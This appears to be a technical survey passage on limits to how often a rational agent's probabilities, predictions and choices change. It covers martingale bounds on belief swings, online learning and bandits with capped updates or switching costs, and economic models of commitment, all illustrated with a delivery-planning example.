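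### Why confidence has no expected direction

A flood report on Tuesday would raise the distributor's agent's probability that the bridge will close on Thursday from 20 to 60 per cent. Since such reports come before 90 per cent of closures and on 15 per cent of other occasions, the agent expects one with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 30 per cent. If no report comes, its probability of a closure falls to 2.86 per cent. The average of the two results, weighted by how likely each is, equals the figure the agent started with:

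0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 2.86% = 20%.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. A coherent agent's probability for any fixed claim is a martingale, whatever kind of evidence arrives. If the agent expected to be more confident tomorrow, it would already have a reason to be more confident today. It may know that a big change is coming, because a report is due, but the average change it expects must be zero. The claim must also stay the same over time. "The bridge will close on Thursday" meets this condition, but "the bridge is closed now" is a different claim every day.

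### The probability of repeated swings

Davis (2013), in *Bounding changes in probability over time*, begins with a single rise. Suppose the agent's probability for a claim is *p*, and some further evidence would raise it to *q*. The claim may turn out true with that evidence or without it, so *p* must be at least *q* times the probability that the evidence appears. Dividing by *q* gives

probability of the evidence ≤ *p*/*q*.

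For the rise from 20 to 60 per cent, the limit is one third, and the flood report's actual probability was 30 per cent. The limit applies to the combined probability of all evidence that would raise the probability of the claim to *q* or higher. When a claim becomes less probable, its negation becomes more probable, so a fall from *p* to *q* has probability at most (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*).

Now suppose the agent's probability goes from 25 to 75 per cent and back. The rise has probability at most 25/75, or one third, and so does the fall. The two together therefore have probability at most 1/9, and a series of four such swings at most 1/81. Davis proves that for any even number *n*, a series of *n* alternating swings of at least *a*, starting in a given direction, has probability at most

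((1 − *a*)/(1 + *a*))ⁿ.

Ten swings of 20 percentage points have a probability of at most (0.8/1.2)¹⁰, which is under 2 per cent. The limit holds even if the pieces of evidence aren't independent. No lower limit is possible, because Davis constructs a random process that reaches this one by swinging between two levels equally far from 50 per cent. Swings centred elsewhere are less probable: going from 10 to 60 per cent and back has a probability of at most 7.4 per cent, compared with 11.1 per cent for 25 to 75 and back. For odd numbers of swings, the limit is slightly higher than this formula gives. A series that starts and ends with a rise has one more rise than falls, and a rise of a given size can be more probable when it starts from a higher level, so the most probable series is centred above 50 per cent. Three swings of 50 points, for example, are most probable between about 31 and 81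 per cent.

A coherent agent's confidence can still swing very widely. Davis describes someone who walks at random along a line until reaching a barrier at 0 or at 50. At position 1, the walker should be 98 per cent sure of ending at 0, and at position 49 only 2 per cent sure. If the walker wanders back and forth between these positions, their confidence swings each time without any mistake on their part. But from either position, the chance of reaching the other before hitting the nearer barrier is only 1 in 49.

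*Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales* (Leike and Hutter, 2018) relates Davis's result to two older theorems. Doob's upcrossing inequality, from 1953, limits the average number of times a martingale rises from one level to a higher one. A betting argument shows why. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the bridge closes, and its price always equals the agent's probability of a closure. A gambler buys one ticket when the price is 25p or less, sells it when the price reaches 75p, and then repeats. Each completed rise earns at least 50p, and the gambler can lose at most 25p, on a last ticket whose price never reaches 75p. Because the prices are fair, the gambler's expected profit is zero, so the average number of completed rises can't exceed one half.

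Dubins' inequality, from 1962, limits the probability of many rises instead of their average number. For the same two levels, the probability of at least *k* rises is at most (1/3)ᵏ. Leike and Hutter derive a weaker form of Davis's limit from it. For four swings of 50 points, their limit is 1/9, while Davis's is 1/81. Theirs is weaker because Dubins' inequality covers every martingale that stays above zero, including those with no upper limit, for which a fall from the upper level to the lower can be almost certain. Falls are also improbable for a martingale that is itself a probability, because it can't exceed 1.

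Leike and Hutter also prove that a coherent agent's expected number of swings in confidence of size *a* is at most 1/*a*. On average, the agent makes at most two swings of 50 percentage points, or ten swings of 10 points, over any length of time and with any amount of evidence.

### A learner that switches forever on tiny differences

A limit on swings in confidence does not always limit changes of answer. Learners often choose an answer by the minimum description length principle, which selects the model that gives the shortest total code for the model and the data together. Leike and Hutter consider such a learner with two equally complex models, one of them true, so that it picks whichever gives the data the higher probability. They construct a false model so close to the true one that, with a probability as near to 100 per cent as they like, the learner switches between the two forever.

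This is compatible with Doob's inequality because the leads keep shrinking. A Bayesian who began with equal confidence in the two models would stay close to 50 per cent and move less each time. The learner's answer keeps changing only because its rule picks whichever model is ahead, however slightly. Each switch also uses computing time.

The distributor's agent could have the same problem if it announced "the bridge will close" whenever its probability was above 50 per cent and "the bridge will stay open" whenever it was below. If it instead announced a closure only at 75 per cent or more, reversed this only at 25 per cent or less, and otherwise kept its last answer, each change of answer would need a swing of at least 50 percentage points. By Leike and Hutter's limit, a coherent agent would then expect to change its answer at most twice. This rule restricts only what the agent announces,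 so its probability can still follow the evidence.

### Confidence can move only as much as the agent learns

Counting swings requires choosing how large a change must be to count as one. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) avoids this choice by adding up the squares of all the changes in an agent's probability *p*. The paper calls this sum movement and measures uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50 per cent and zero at certainty. For a coherent agent with a correct model, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

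The proof takes one line of algebra. If the probability goes from *p* to *q*, movement minus uncertainty reduction is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

The agent knows *p* in advance, and the expected value of *q* is *p*, so the right-hand side averages zero. In the bridge example, a flood report produces a movement of 0.16 and raises uncertainty from 0.16 to 0.24. If no report comes, the movement is about 0.03 and uncertainty drops almost to zero. Averaged over the two cases, movement and the reduction in uncertainty are both 0.069.

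An agent that starts at 50 per cent and eventually learns the truth has an initial uncertainty of 0.25, so its expected total movement is also 0.25. A step of one percentage point contributes 0.0001, so the agent needs 2,500 steps on average if every step is that size, or 25 if every step is ten points. An online discussion, *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, uses this arithmetic to argue that a well-calibrated forecaster of whether AI will cause a catastrophe might reasonably have many weeks in which their forecast moves by a point.

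Participants in that discussion also point out that the average may be a poor guide to a typical case. An agent that starts at 1 per cent and moves in one-point steps needs 99 steps on average, but half the time its first step takes it to zero, where it stops. Real evidence also arrives unevenly. Someone who gives a 50 per cent chance to a catastrophe that could strike at any time in the next ten years, with no warning signs, would lower that figure by about a tenth of a point a week while nothing happened. A revision budget of 25 changes would therefore be more than enough for one coherent agent and far too small for another that starts with the same confidence.

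The identity can reveal excessive movement even in a single series of beliefs. If an agent starts at 50 per cent, its total movement can't exceed 5 more than 5 per cent of the time, because the average would then be above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin prove that this cutoff can be lowered to about 2.07, and their calculations suggest that the true figure is nearer 1.31. Nine swings between 25 and 75 per cent add up to 2.25, which exceeds the proven cutoff. Too little movement is harder to detect in one series, because a coherent observer's beliefs may also move very little. For example, if a politician will lose an election only by making a gaffe, the observer's confidence in a win may rise from 50 per cent to certainty in tiny steps as the gaffe-free days pass, with almost no total movement.

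These results rely on probabilities having a fixed scale from 0 to 1. An estimate of a ship's arrival time or a week's fuel cost has no such scale. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of such estimates, however volatile, can be highly probable under some process. For estimates, expected squared movement equals the expected reduction in variance, so an observer would need to know how uncertain the agent was as well as how often its estimate changed.

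### Forecasters, a baseball algorithm and betting markets

Augenblick and Rabin tested the identity on 593,218 probability assessments by 3,408 volunteers, who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20 per cent greater than uncertainty reduction, and 64 per cent of the forecasters revised their beliefs too much. Random reporting errors would explain this only if they were implausibly large, with a standard deviation of 13 points for beliefs near 50 per cent. Forecasters who revised too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second, with a correlation of 0.23, or 0.71 among those who made more assessments than average.

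The statistics website FanGraphs uses results from similar past situations to estimate each team's chance of winning after every play of a baseball game. Over 11,753 games, its probabilities moved 7 per cent less than they should have. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair fit the identity more closely. They moved 4.6 per cent too much across 286,257 sporting events, and 1.2 per cent too much once Augenblick and Rabin left out the smallest trades. But a price isn't one person's belief, so these results are weak evidence of how coherent the individual bettors were.

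An average can also be close to the correct value because opposite errors cancel out. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 people a card from one of two decks and asked how likely it was to have come from each. When the mix of suits differed little between the decks, the card was weak evidence, and people changed their estimates too much. They treated the weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. When the card was strong evidence, they changed their estimates too little. A 2023 version of the paper puts the switch from overreaction to underreaction at the point where the more common suit makes up 64 per cent of a deck.

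Another 500 participants, all basketball fans, overreacted to baskets in the first quarter of a hypothetical game and underreacted in the fourth, when a basket matters more. Prices of options on the S&P 500 share index similarly implied too much movement when the options had months to run, but in the last two weeks before expiry the excess disappeared or reversed. Restraining all updates equally would reduce the overreaction to weak evidence but worsen the underreaction to strong evidence.

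Ordinary accuracy checks can miss excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a forecaster who forgets all earlier evidence and reports only what the latest item implies would be well calibrated, meaning that events given an 80 per cent chance would happen 80 per cent of the time. Yet the forecaster's beliefs would swing forever without becoming more certain. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that five leading language models also overreacted to new experimental data, even after a correction for noise in measuring the models' beliefs.

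### When the agent's model is wrong

All these limits use the agent's own probabilities, so they apply to how often its confidence actually swings only if its model of the evidence is correct.

Suppose the distributor's agent assumes that a haulage firm is either reliable, and on time on 70 per cent of mornings, or unreliable, and on time on 30 per cent. The firm is actually on time on half of all mornings. Starting from equal odds, the agent will be 93 per cent sure that the firm is reliable whenever it has seen three more punctual mornings than late ones, and 7 per cent sure whenever it has seen three more late ones. The difference between the two counts behaves like the difference between heads and tails in tosses of a fair coin, which is certain to keep returning to both three ahead and three behind. The agent therefore swings between 7 and 93 per cent forever, although it would calculate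 the probability of ten such swings as less than one in a hundred billion.

The agent's updates all follow Bayes' rule, so the fault is in its list of possibilities. If the agent added "on time on half of all mornings" to the list, its confidence would settle. Capping its updates would also stop the swings, but it would leave the agent with one of two wrong answers and hide the evidence that the list was incomplete. Frequent large swings are a good reason to check the agent's model and arithmetic before restricting its updates.

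A wrong model can also make an agent's confidence drift in a particular direction. If the river gauge is faulty and produces flood reports 60 per cent of the time regardless of the state of the bridge, an agent that started at 20 per cent will be at 37 per cent on average after the next report is due. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) analyses agents that misjudge a source of information when there are two possible answers. On average, their beliefs drift towards one particular answer, further towards whichever answer they already favour, or away from the answer they favour. The faulty gauge causes the last kind of drift, since an agent that started at 80 per cent would fall to 70 per cent on average.

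### Limiting a coherent agent's updates

A coherent agent with a good model rarely makes many large swings in confidence, even without a rule against them. If a manager imposes such a limit on its beliefs, the agent stops being coherent.

Take a threshold rule that lets the agent change its probability only when the evidence calls for a move of at least 20 points. The flood report calls for a move of 40, so the agent goes from 20 to 60 per cent. The absence of a report calls for a move of 17, so the agent stays at 20. Its average probability after the report is due is now

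0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 20% = 32%,

although the bridge still closes only 20 per cent of the time. The rule lets alarming news through and blocks the mildly reassuring news that should balance it.

A limit on the size of each change has a different fault, which is that it makes the agent's later changes predictable. If the agent may move only ten percentage points a day, a flood report raises its confidence from 20 to 30 per cent on the first day, and anyone who knows the rule can predict 40 on the second and 50 on the third. An agent that traded the £1 tickets at its stated probabilities would sell one for 30p and, if no other news came, buy it back the next day for 40p, losing 10p.

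A cap on the number of changes creates a conflict once the agent has used them all and keeps reading reports. Its own model then implies a 60 per cent chance that the bridge will close, but the rule requires the agent to keep saying 20 per cent.

An agent can update less often and stay coherent if the limit applies to when it takes in evidence. Augenblick and Rabin note that their identity still holds for someone who misses a signal, or whose beliefs an observer checks only occasionally. So an agent stays coherent if it reads the river reports at noon each day and then updates fully on all of them. Until noon it acts on old information, which makes its predictions less accurate.

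## Proofs of how much accuracy is lost when updates are capped

Learning theorists have worked out how many extra mistakes an agent makes by acting on old information between updates. Their results cover learners that are limited in how often they may update and learners that are penalized for each update.

Suppose the distributor's agent predicts whether each order will arrive late. A wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, so the agent's cumulative loss is the number of mistakes it makes. When no available rule is perfect, theorists usually measure regret instead, which is the agent's cumulative loss minus that of the best single rule it could have kept throughout, chosen in hindsight. If the agent makes 130 mistakes and the best fixed rule would have made 100, its regret is 30.

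### Twenty updates in a million rounds

*How to Retrain Online Models Optimally with Few Updates* (Sima, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that makes one prediction per round for *T* rounds and may replace its predictor at most *S* times. The learner sees the right answer after every round and can store it, so the cap limits only retraining. In the basic setting, all examples come from the same unknown distribution, and some rule available to the learner fits them all.

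The analysis uses the learning curve, which gives the expected loss on a new example after training on *t* earlier ones. A learner that retrains every round has a cumulative loss equal to the area under this curve. A learner that retrains rarely keeps the same expected loss until its next update, so its cumulative loss is the area under a staircase that touches the curve at each update and otherwise lies on or above it.

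Sima and colleagues prove that updating only at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on at most doubles the expected loss of updating every round. For a million rounds, that takes twenty updates. The proof compares neighbouring blocks of rounds. After its update at round 8, the learner makes eight predictions with a predictor trained on eight examples. A learner that updated every round made its previous four predictions with only four to seven examples, so its expected loss on each was at least as high as the expected loss on each of the eight. The total expected loss on the eight predictions is therefore at most twice the total on those four. The same comparison works for every later block, and adding up the blocks gives the factor of two.

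The learner doesn't need to know the shape of the curve or how long the task will last. The proof assumes that more data never make the learner worse on average, but a similar result holds if the curve fluctuates by at most a constant factor.

### Managing with fewer

A learner that knows how fast its error falls can manage with fewer updates. Suppose the error falls as 1/*t*, as it does, apart from logarithmic factors, for many yes-or-no classification problems. Sima and colleagues' schedule then places the updates at rounds

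*T*^(*i*/(*S*+1)), for *i* = 1, 2, …, *S*.

Each update's round number is *T*^(1/(*S*+1)) times the previous one's. A block that runs from round *a* to round *b* has fewer than *b* rounds, each with an error of about 1/*a*, so its loss is at most about *b*/*a*, which equals *T*^(1/(*S*+1)). There are *S* + 1 blocks, so the total loss is of order (*S* + 1)*T*^(1/(*S*+1)). Ignoring constants, the losses for a million rounds are as follows.

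| Updates allowed | Rounds at which the learner updates | Cumulative loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 100; 10,000 | 300 |
| 3 | 32; 1,000; 31,623 | 126 |
| 5 | 10; 100; 1,000; 10,000; 100,000 | 60 |

A learner that retrained every round would lose about 14. The first update removes 99.8 per cent of the loss, and going from three updates to five prevents only 66 more mistakes.

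Many learners improve more slowly than this. If the error falls as 1/√*t*, even a learner that retrains every round loses about 2,000 in a million rounds, and a learner with very few updates can come within a constant factor of that. The loss is of order *T*^(2/3) with one update (at round 10,000 in this example), *T*^(4/7) with two, and *T*^(8/15) with three, compared with *T*^(1/2) for retraining every round. Each extra update therefore roughly halves the gap between the exponent and one half. Once that gap is below about 1/log *T*, closing it further would change the loss only by a constant factor. The number of updates needed to reach that point grows as log log *T*, so squaring the number of rounds adds only about one update. The same argument works whenever the error falls as 1/*t*^α with α below 1, but it takes more updates as α approaches 1.

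Sima and colleagues tested this schedule on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. A small neural network classified up to 10,000 digits one at a time, receiving each label only after its prediction. One version took a training step after every digit. The other retrained only at the scheduled rounds, which by the formula are about rounds 136, 1,585 and 5,412 in a run of 10,000. The version on the schedule made three to four times as many mistakes as the one that trained after every digit.

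A constant factor like this is consistent with the theory, but the measured ratio was still growing slowly as the runs got longer. Many managers would also reject a system that made three times as many errors, however little it cost to maintain. Besides updating at different times, the two versions trained differently. At each update, the first took one small step on 256 stored images, while the second trained twice on everything it had seen.

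### What the learner has to know

A learner needs the exponent α to use the log log *T* schedule. Sima and colleagues give an algorithm that estimates α from the learner's own mistakes and needs about as few updates. But this requires the learning curve to follow a single power law closely. They construct a steadily falling curve that stays between two different power laws, on which every schedule with so few updates does far worse than constant retraining.

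No update rule works well in every environment when the cap is tight. The proof uses two environments that differ only in which prediction rules the learner can choose from. If the learner may update only twice and uses its past mistakes to decide when, without knowing which environment it is in, then in at least one of them its loss will exceed the best possible by a factor that grows as a power of *T*. The doubling schedule doesn't contradict this result because it uses about log₂ *T* updates instead of two.

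### When the data change

The doubling schedule can fail badly if conditions change. In a run of a million rounds, its last update comes at round 524,288. If a new motorway opens just after that and changes every delivery time, the learner keeps its outdated predictor for the remaining 475,712 rounds.

Suppose the world changes abruptly at nine known moments that divide the million rounds into ten equal stretches. Suppose also that the learner has ten updates and its error falls as 1/*t* within each stretch. Sima and colleagues' method uses one update per stretch. The learner waits about 316 rounds after each change, then retrains on only the data collected since that change. Ignoring constants, it loses about 632 per stretch, or 6,300 in total. If the world never changed, the total loss with ten updates would be about 39.

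A learner that doesn't know when changes will come can detect them by tracking its mistakes. Sima and colleagues' algorithm compares the number of mistakes since the last update with the number expected by chance. When there are too many, it infers that the world has changed, ignores the older data and collects new examples before retraining. With high probability, its loss is within logarithmic factors of the loss of a learner told when the changes occur. A change can go unnoticed only if it causes few extra mistakes. However, the algorithm does use the number of changes to divide up its budget.

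Gradual drift is harder to handle with a cap. If the probability of any event can shift by at most γ per round, the same algorithm makes about *T*γ^(1/3) mistakes over *T* rounds and needs about as many updates. When γ is one in a million, a million rounds bring about 10,000 mistakes and 10,000 updates, or one update every hundred rounds for as long as the drift lasts. Peter Bartlett showed in 1992 that even a learner that updates every round can't guarantee fewer than about *T*γ^(1/2) mistakes, which is 1,000 in this example, and nobody has closed the gap between the two bounds.

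*A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Huang and Wang, 2024) gives a threshold rule for deciding how much old data a learner should use when the world is changing. Starting from the most recent data, the learner considers longer and longer stretches of history and uses the longest one whose answer doesn't do significantly worse on recent data than the answers from shorter stretches. Huang and Wang measure success by dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best decision in each period instead of the best fixed one. Apart from logarithmic factors, the rule's dynamic regret is the lowest any method can guarantee, even though the learner doesn't know how fast the world is changing. The rule makes the answers steadier but doesn't cap how often they change.

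Another option is to penalize each update. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) adds a fixed penalty for each retraining to the total error and looks for the schedule with the lowest sum. It proves an upper limit on how many retrainings the best schedule can include, but the limit is loose. If each retraining counts as 100 errors, and successive models differ in error rate by at most one percentage point, the limit for 1,000 rounds is 900 retrainings.

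### When the learner sees only one example per update

The learners so far see the right answer every round. In many applications, checking an answer costs money, so the learner sees one only when it updates. Devulapalli, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Continuous-Time Online Learning*, analyse this case without assuming anything about how the data arise. Apart from logarithmic factors, the lowest regret a learner can guarantee with *S* updates over a period of length *T* is

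*T* × √(*d*/*S*).

Here *d* is the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on a learner when one of the available rules fits all the data. If *d* is 1, a learner allowed 100 updates has a regret of about a tenth of *T*. Halving the regret takes four times as many updates, far more than in a fixed world.

The timing of updates matters if the data can react to them. Suppose the learner divides time into equal blocks and looks once in each, at a random moment. An opponent can show easy examples until the learner looks, then hard ones until the block ends, because the learner won't look again before then. Devulapalli and colleagues show that the learner loses at least a quarter of *T* this way, however many blocks it uses. They fix this by choosing each update time at random from an interval that starts at the previous update, so the opponent can never be sure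 it has time before the next one. Publishing update times in advance would help people plan around them, but it would also help such an opponent.

### Choosing between actions when each switch has a cost

Now suppose the distributor's agent hires one of several haulage firms each day. Its daily loss depends on how that firm performs, and each change of firm adds 1 to its total loss. Theorists first assume that an opponent fixes every firm's losses in advance. With full information, the agent learns each evening how every firm would have done, while with bandit feedback, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, it learns only how the firm it hired did.

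Without switching costs, the lowest regret the agent can guarantee is of order √*T* under both full information and bandit feedback. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proved that with these costs, it stays at √*T* under full information but rises to about *T*^(2/3) under bandit feedback. Over a million days, that is the difference between about 1,000 and 10,000.

An agent with bandit feedback has to switch firms to learn, whereas an agent with full information can study every firm without hiring it. Suppose the weather raises and lowers every firm's losses together, and one firm is better than the rest by a small amount ε each day. If the agent stays with one firm, it can't tell whether a good week is due to the firm or to the weather. It learns about the difference only by switching and comparing the losses just before and just after. Detecting a difference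 of ε takes about 1/ε² switches, which add 1/ε² to the total loss if each switch adds one unit. Failing to detect it adds up to ε*T* over *T* days. An opponent who sets ε at *T*^(−1/3) makes both amounts equal to *T*^(2/3). Over a million days, the agent must either switch about 10,000 times or accept a firm that is worse by a hundredth of a unit every day.

*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) had already made this argument for losses that can drift without limit. Dekel and colleagues extended it to losses between 0 and 1. An ordinary random walk would drift out of that range, so they base each day's weather on an earlier day's, and the number of days between the two is always a power of two. This keeps the weather within the range while still hiding the difference between the firms.

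The agent can come close to this rate by keeping each firm for a block of about *T*^(1/3) days, which is 100 days when *T* is a million. It then makes only 10,000 choices, and its regret is about √10,000 = 100 blocks of 100 days each, which is again 10,000. Until recently, nobody knew whether a better method existed. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, proves that one does. Its regret is smaller by a factor of about (log *T*)^(2/3), and no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Gan's learner switches at random moments inside each block and gives more weight to losses close to a switch, when the weather has had the least time to change.

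Fixed blocks are also a poor choice under full information. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) derives a regret bound of order *T*^(2/3) for a learner that redraws its choice at the start of each block. A lazy learner, which keeps its current choice most of the time and redraws it only as its preferences shift, achieves regret of order √*T*.

Some agents get feedback between these two extremes. For instance, hiring one firm might also reveal how its regular subcontractor is doing. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) works out the lowest possible regret with switching costs, up to logarithmic factors, for every pattern of which actions reveal the outcomes of which others.

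### A hard cap on switches

A cap limits the number of switches instead of penalizing each one. *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2018) establishes the lowest possible regret for every cap *S*, up to logarithmic factors. Under full information, a cap does not increase regret over *T* rounds if it allows at least about √*T* switches, or 1,000 in a million rounds. Under a tighter cap, regret is of order *T*/*S*, so a learner limited to 100 switches in a million rounds has a regret of about 10,000.

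Under bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the outcome of the action it took, lowering the cap on switches always increases regret. For any fixed number of actions, regret over *T* rounds with at most *S* switches is of order *T*/√*S*. Over a million rounds, that is about 10,000 with 10,000 switches and about 100,000 with 100 switches. The learner can achieve this rate by dividing the rounds into *S* blocks of *T*/*S* rounds and keeping the same action throughout each block. If each block is treated as a single round, regret is about √*S* blocks, or √*S* × *T*/*S* = *T*/√*S* rounds.

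Altschuler and Talwar also show how a cap on switches corresponds to a penalty for each switch. With two actions and bandit feedback, a penalty of 1 per switch leads to the same order of regret over a million rounds as a cap of about 10,000 switches. A higher penalty corresponds to a tighter cap. But many algorithms designed for a penalty keep the number of switches low only on average, so a manager who needs a guarantee can't use them unchanged. Altschuler and Talwar give the first full-information algorithms that keep both regret and switches low with high probability.

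All these results assume that the opponent can't see what the learner does. If it can, a capped learner can do very badly. Suppose there are two actions, and in each round the opponent assigns a loss of 1 to the action the learner took in the previous round and 0 to the other. A learner allowed 100 switches in a million rounds loses 1 in almost every round, while sticking to the better of the two actions would have lost at most 500,000 in total. The learner's regret is therefore at least about 499,900. Devulapalli and colleagues' learner can cope with an opponent that reacts to it because it can hedge, for example by predicting 50 per cent, but an agent that has to hire a single firm can't hedge.

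Much smaller caps are enough when each firm's average performance never changes and its daily results vary randomly around that average. *Phase Transitions in Bandits with Switching Constraints* (Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2019) shows that with two firms and one switch, regret grows in proportion to *T*, because an agent that tries the second firm can never go back to the first. Regret is of order *T*^(2/3) with two switches, *T*^(4/7) with three and *T*^(8/15) with four. These exponents match those in Sima and colleagues' schedule for an error of 1/√*t*, because the uncertainty in an average also falls as one over the square root of the number of observations.

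With more firms, regret improves in steps. If there are ten, any cap from 10 to 18 switches gives regret of order *T*^(2/3), and the agent needs 19 to reach *T*^(4/7). This is because a further comparison may require another pass through all the firms, which takes nine more switches. In Simchi-Levi and Xu's simplest algorithm, each pass is longer than the last. The agent tries each remaining firm in turn, drops those that are clearly worse, and starts the next pass with the firm it is already using. At the end, it settles on the firm with the best record. With *K* firms, about *K* log log *T* switches are both necessary and sufficient for regret of order √*T*.

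A penalty for each switch matters even less in a fixed environment. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) finds that these penalties don't affect the best achievable regret in the long run, because the agent needs to switch so rarely.

### Reinforcement learning with few policy changes

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a series of actions, each of which can change the situation, or state, it faces next. Its policy specifies what to do in each state. A hospital using such an agent to recommend treatments might have to review every new policy, so researchers have looked for algorithms that rarely change the policy.

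Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost*, give one whose regret grows as √*T* while the number of policy changes is of order

steps × states × actions × log log *T*,

where "steps" means the number of actions in one episode of the task. Earlier algorithms with such low regret needed a number that grew as log *T*. Qiao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with regret of order √*T* can manage with fewer, apart from a constant factor. Any algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero needs at least about steps × states × actions. This can still be a large number. A task with 10 steps, 100 states and 5 actions already gives 5,000, since each combination may need testing.

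An algorithm that limits policy changes may need a lot of data before its guarantee takes effect. *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the first algorithm that keeps this initial period short while also achieving near-optimal regret and a number of policy changes that grows only as log *T*. *Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the number of policy changes grows at most logarithmically with the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. If one action is clearly the best, the agent seldom tries the others, so they add few changes.

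In larger problems, the agent has to generalise from states it has seen to states it hasn't. *A Tutorial* (2025) reports that the number of policy changes in these problems provably must grow at least as fast as log log *T*, but the best known algorithms need log *T*. It adds that algorithms in practical use still change policy almost as often as they collect data.

### When to use a limited number of updates

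In a fixed world, a learner should make its updates early and at widening intervals, because its first few examples improve its predictions the most and later updates need many more examples to make a comparable difference. In a changing world, it should save some updates, because a change can make its old data misleading at any time. *RCCDA* (2025) describes rules that do this with an allowance of updates that builds up over time. One rule uses the allowance only after the loss has risen three times in a row, and another only when the loss exceeds its highest level in the last 40 steps by a set margin. An agent that doesn't know which kind of world it is in could follow the doubling schedule and save a few extra updates for when it makes more mistakes than chance would explain.

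Simchi-Levi and Xu's own examples suggest that this advice is wrong to treat a revision as a burden only on the learner, or as an equal burden every time. When Uber announces a new bonus scheme, drivers rearrange their working hours, so frequent changes force them to do this repeatedly. The discount marketplace Groupon limited price changes partly to avoid confusing its customers. In a field experiment at Groupon, a pricing method that allowed only one price change raised revenue and market share significantly.

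These reactions are the reason for the cap, but regret doesn't include them. Simchi-Levi and Xu do let the switching cost depend on which two actions are involved. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) chooses the number and timing of updates by weighing their value against the risk that a new policy is worse than the current one. Neither model makes a change count for more as more people come to rely on the current answer. Both would treat moving the supermarket's delivery on Monday, before anyone has read the plan, the same as moving it at five on Thursday morning, when four people are already on their way to unload it.

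## Economic and game-theory models of partial commitment

The supermarket hires unloaders because it expects the distributor to deliver on Thursday as planned. If it expected the plan to change again, it would hire nobody until the lorry arrived. Economists start from this reaction and ask when an agent gains by limiting its own later choices, and how much freedom it should keep.

### Why an agent might bind itself

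An agent's preferences may change as a choice comes closer. A person offered £100 in ten weeks or £110 in eleven may now prefer the £110 but take the £100 when the tenth week arrives. Someone who foresees this could ask today for the £100 option to be withdrawn. Acting now to remove or penalise one's own later options is called precommitment. The economist Robert Strotz modelled such a person in the 1950s. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, credit models of this kind with first formalising the value of commitment.

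Binding oneself can also change what other people do. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the ability to concede. If the distributor signs a contract that fines it £10,000 for paying any haulier more than £500, a haulier that knows about the contract has little reason to hold out for £600.

The third reason arises when people act on forecasts of a policy. In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a flood plain. A government would like nobody to build there, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences. But once houses are built, its best choice is to defend them, and builders who foresee this build anyway. Although the government's preferences never change, its plan is time-inconsistent, meaning that the plan is best when made but the government will later want to abandon it even if nothing unexpected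 happens. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) quotes Kydland and Prescott's conclusion that economic planning is "a game against rational economic agents".

In all three cases the agent does better if it can make its later self keep to the plan. (Philosophers debating the toxin puzzle and resolute choice disagree about whether a rational agent could do this by resolve alone.) But an agent that binds itself completely can no longer respond to new information.

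### An illustration over twenty periods

The following invented example compares four rules. An agent has a plan for 20 periods. In each period there is a 10 per cent chance of a good reason to revise the plan, and the agent gains 10 if it acts on that reason. There is also a 30 per cent chance of a temptation. The agent loses 4 if it gives in, although giving in feels like a gain of 2 at the time. The agent acts on whatever feels worthwhile.

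With full discretion, the agent acts on everything and expects to make

20 × (0.1 × 10 − 0.3 × 4) = −4.

If the agent can never revise its commitment, it makes 0. Charging it 3 per revision stops it from giving in to temptations, which feel like a gain of only 2, but still lets it act on good reasons. It expects two good reasons, each worth 7 after the charge, for a total of 14.

An agent with a revision budget of two loses about 1 in total if it uses both revisions on the first two occasions that arise. Three out of four occasions are temptations, where revising loses 4, and the rest are good reasons to revise, where it gains 10, so each revision is worth an average of 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 4 = −0.5. An agent patient enough to save both revisions for good reasons would gain about 15, so the cap works well only if the agent has the self-control it was supposed to lack.

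Now let the temptation feel like a gain of 12, while still costing 4.

| Rule | Expected total if the temptation feels like 2 | Expected total if it feels like 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Revise freely | −4 | −4 |
| Never revise | 0 | 0 |
| Pay 3 for each revision | +14 | −28 |
| Revise at most twice, on the first occasions | −1 | −1 |

The price is now the worst rule, because the agent gives in to every temptation and pays 3 each time. No other price would stop the temptations without also stopping the revisions made for good reasons. A price below 10 allows every revision, a price between 10 and 12 allows only the temptations, and a price above 12 allows none. The cap doesn't separate good reasons from temptations either, but it limits the agent's loss to 8, even if the agent uses both revisions on temptations.

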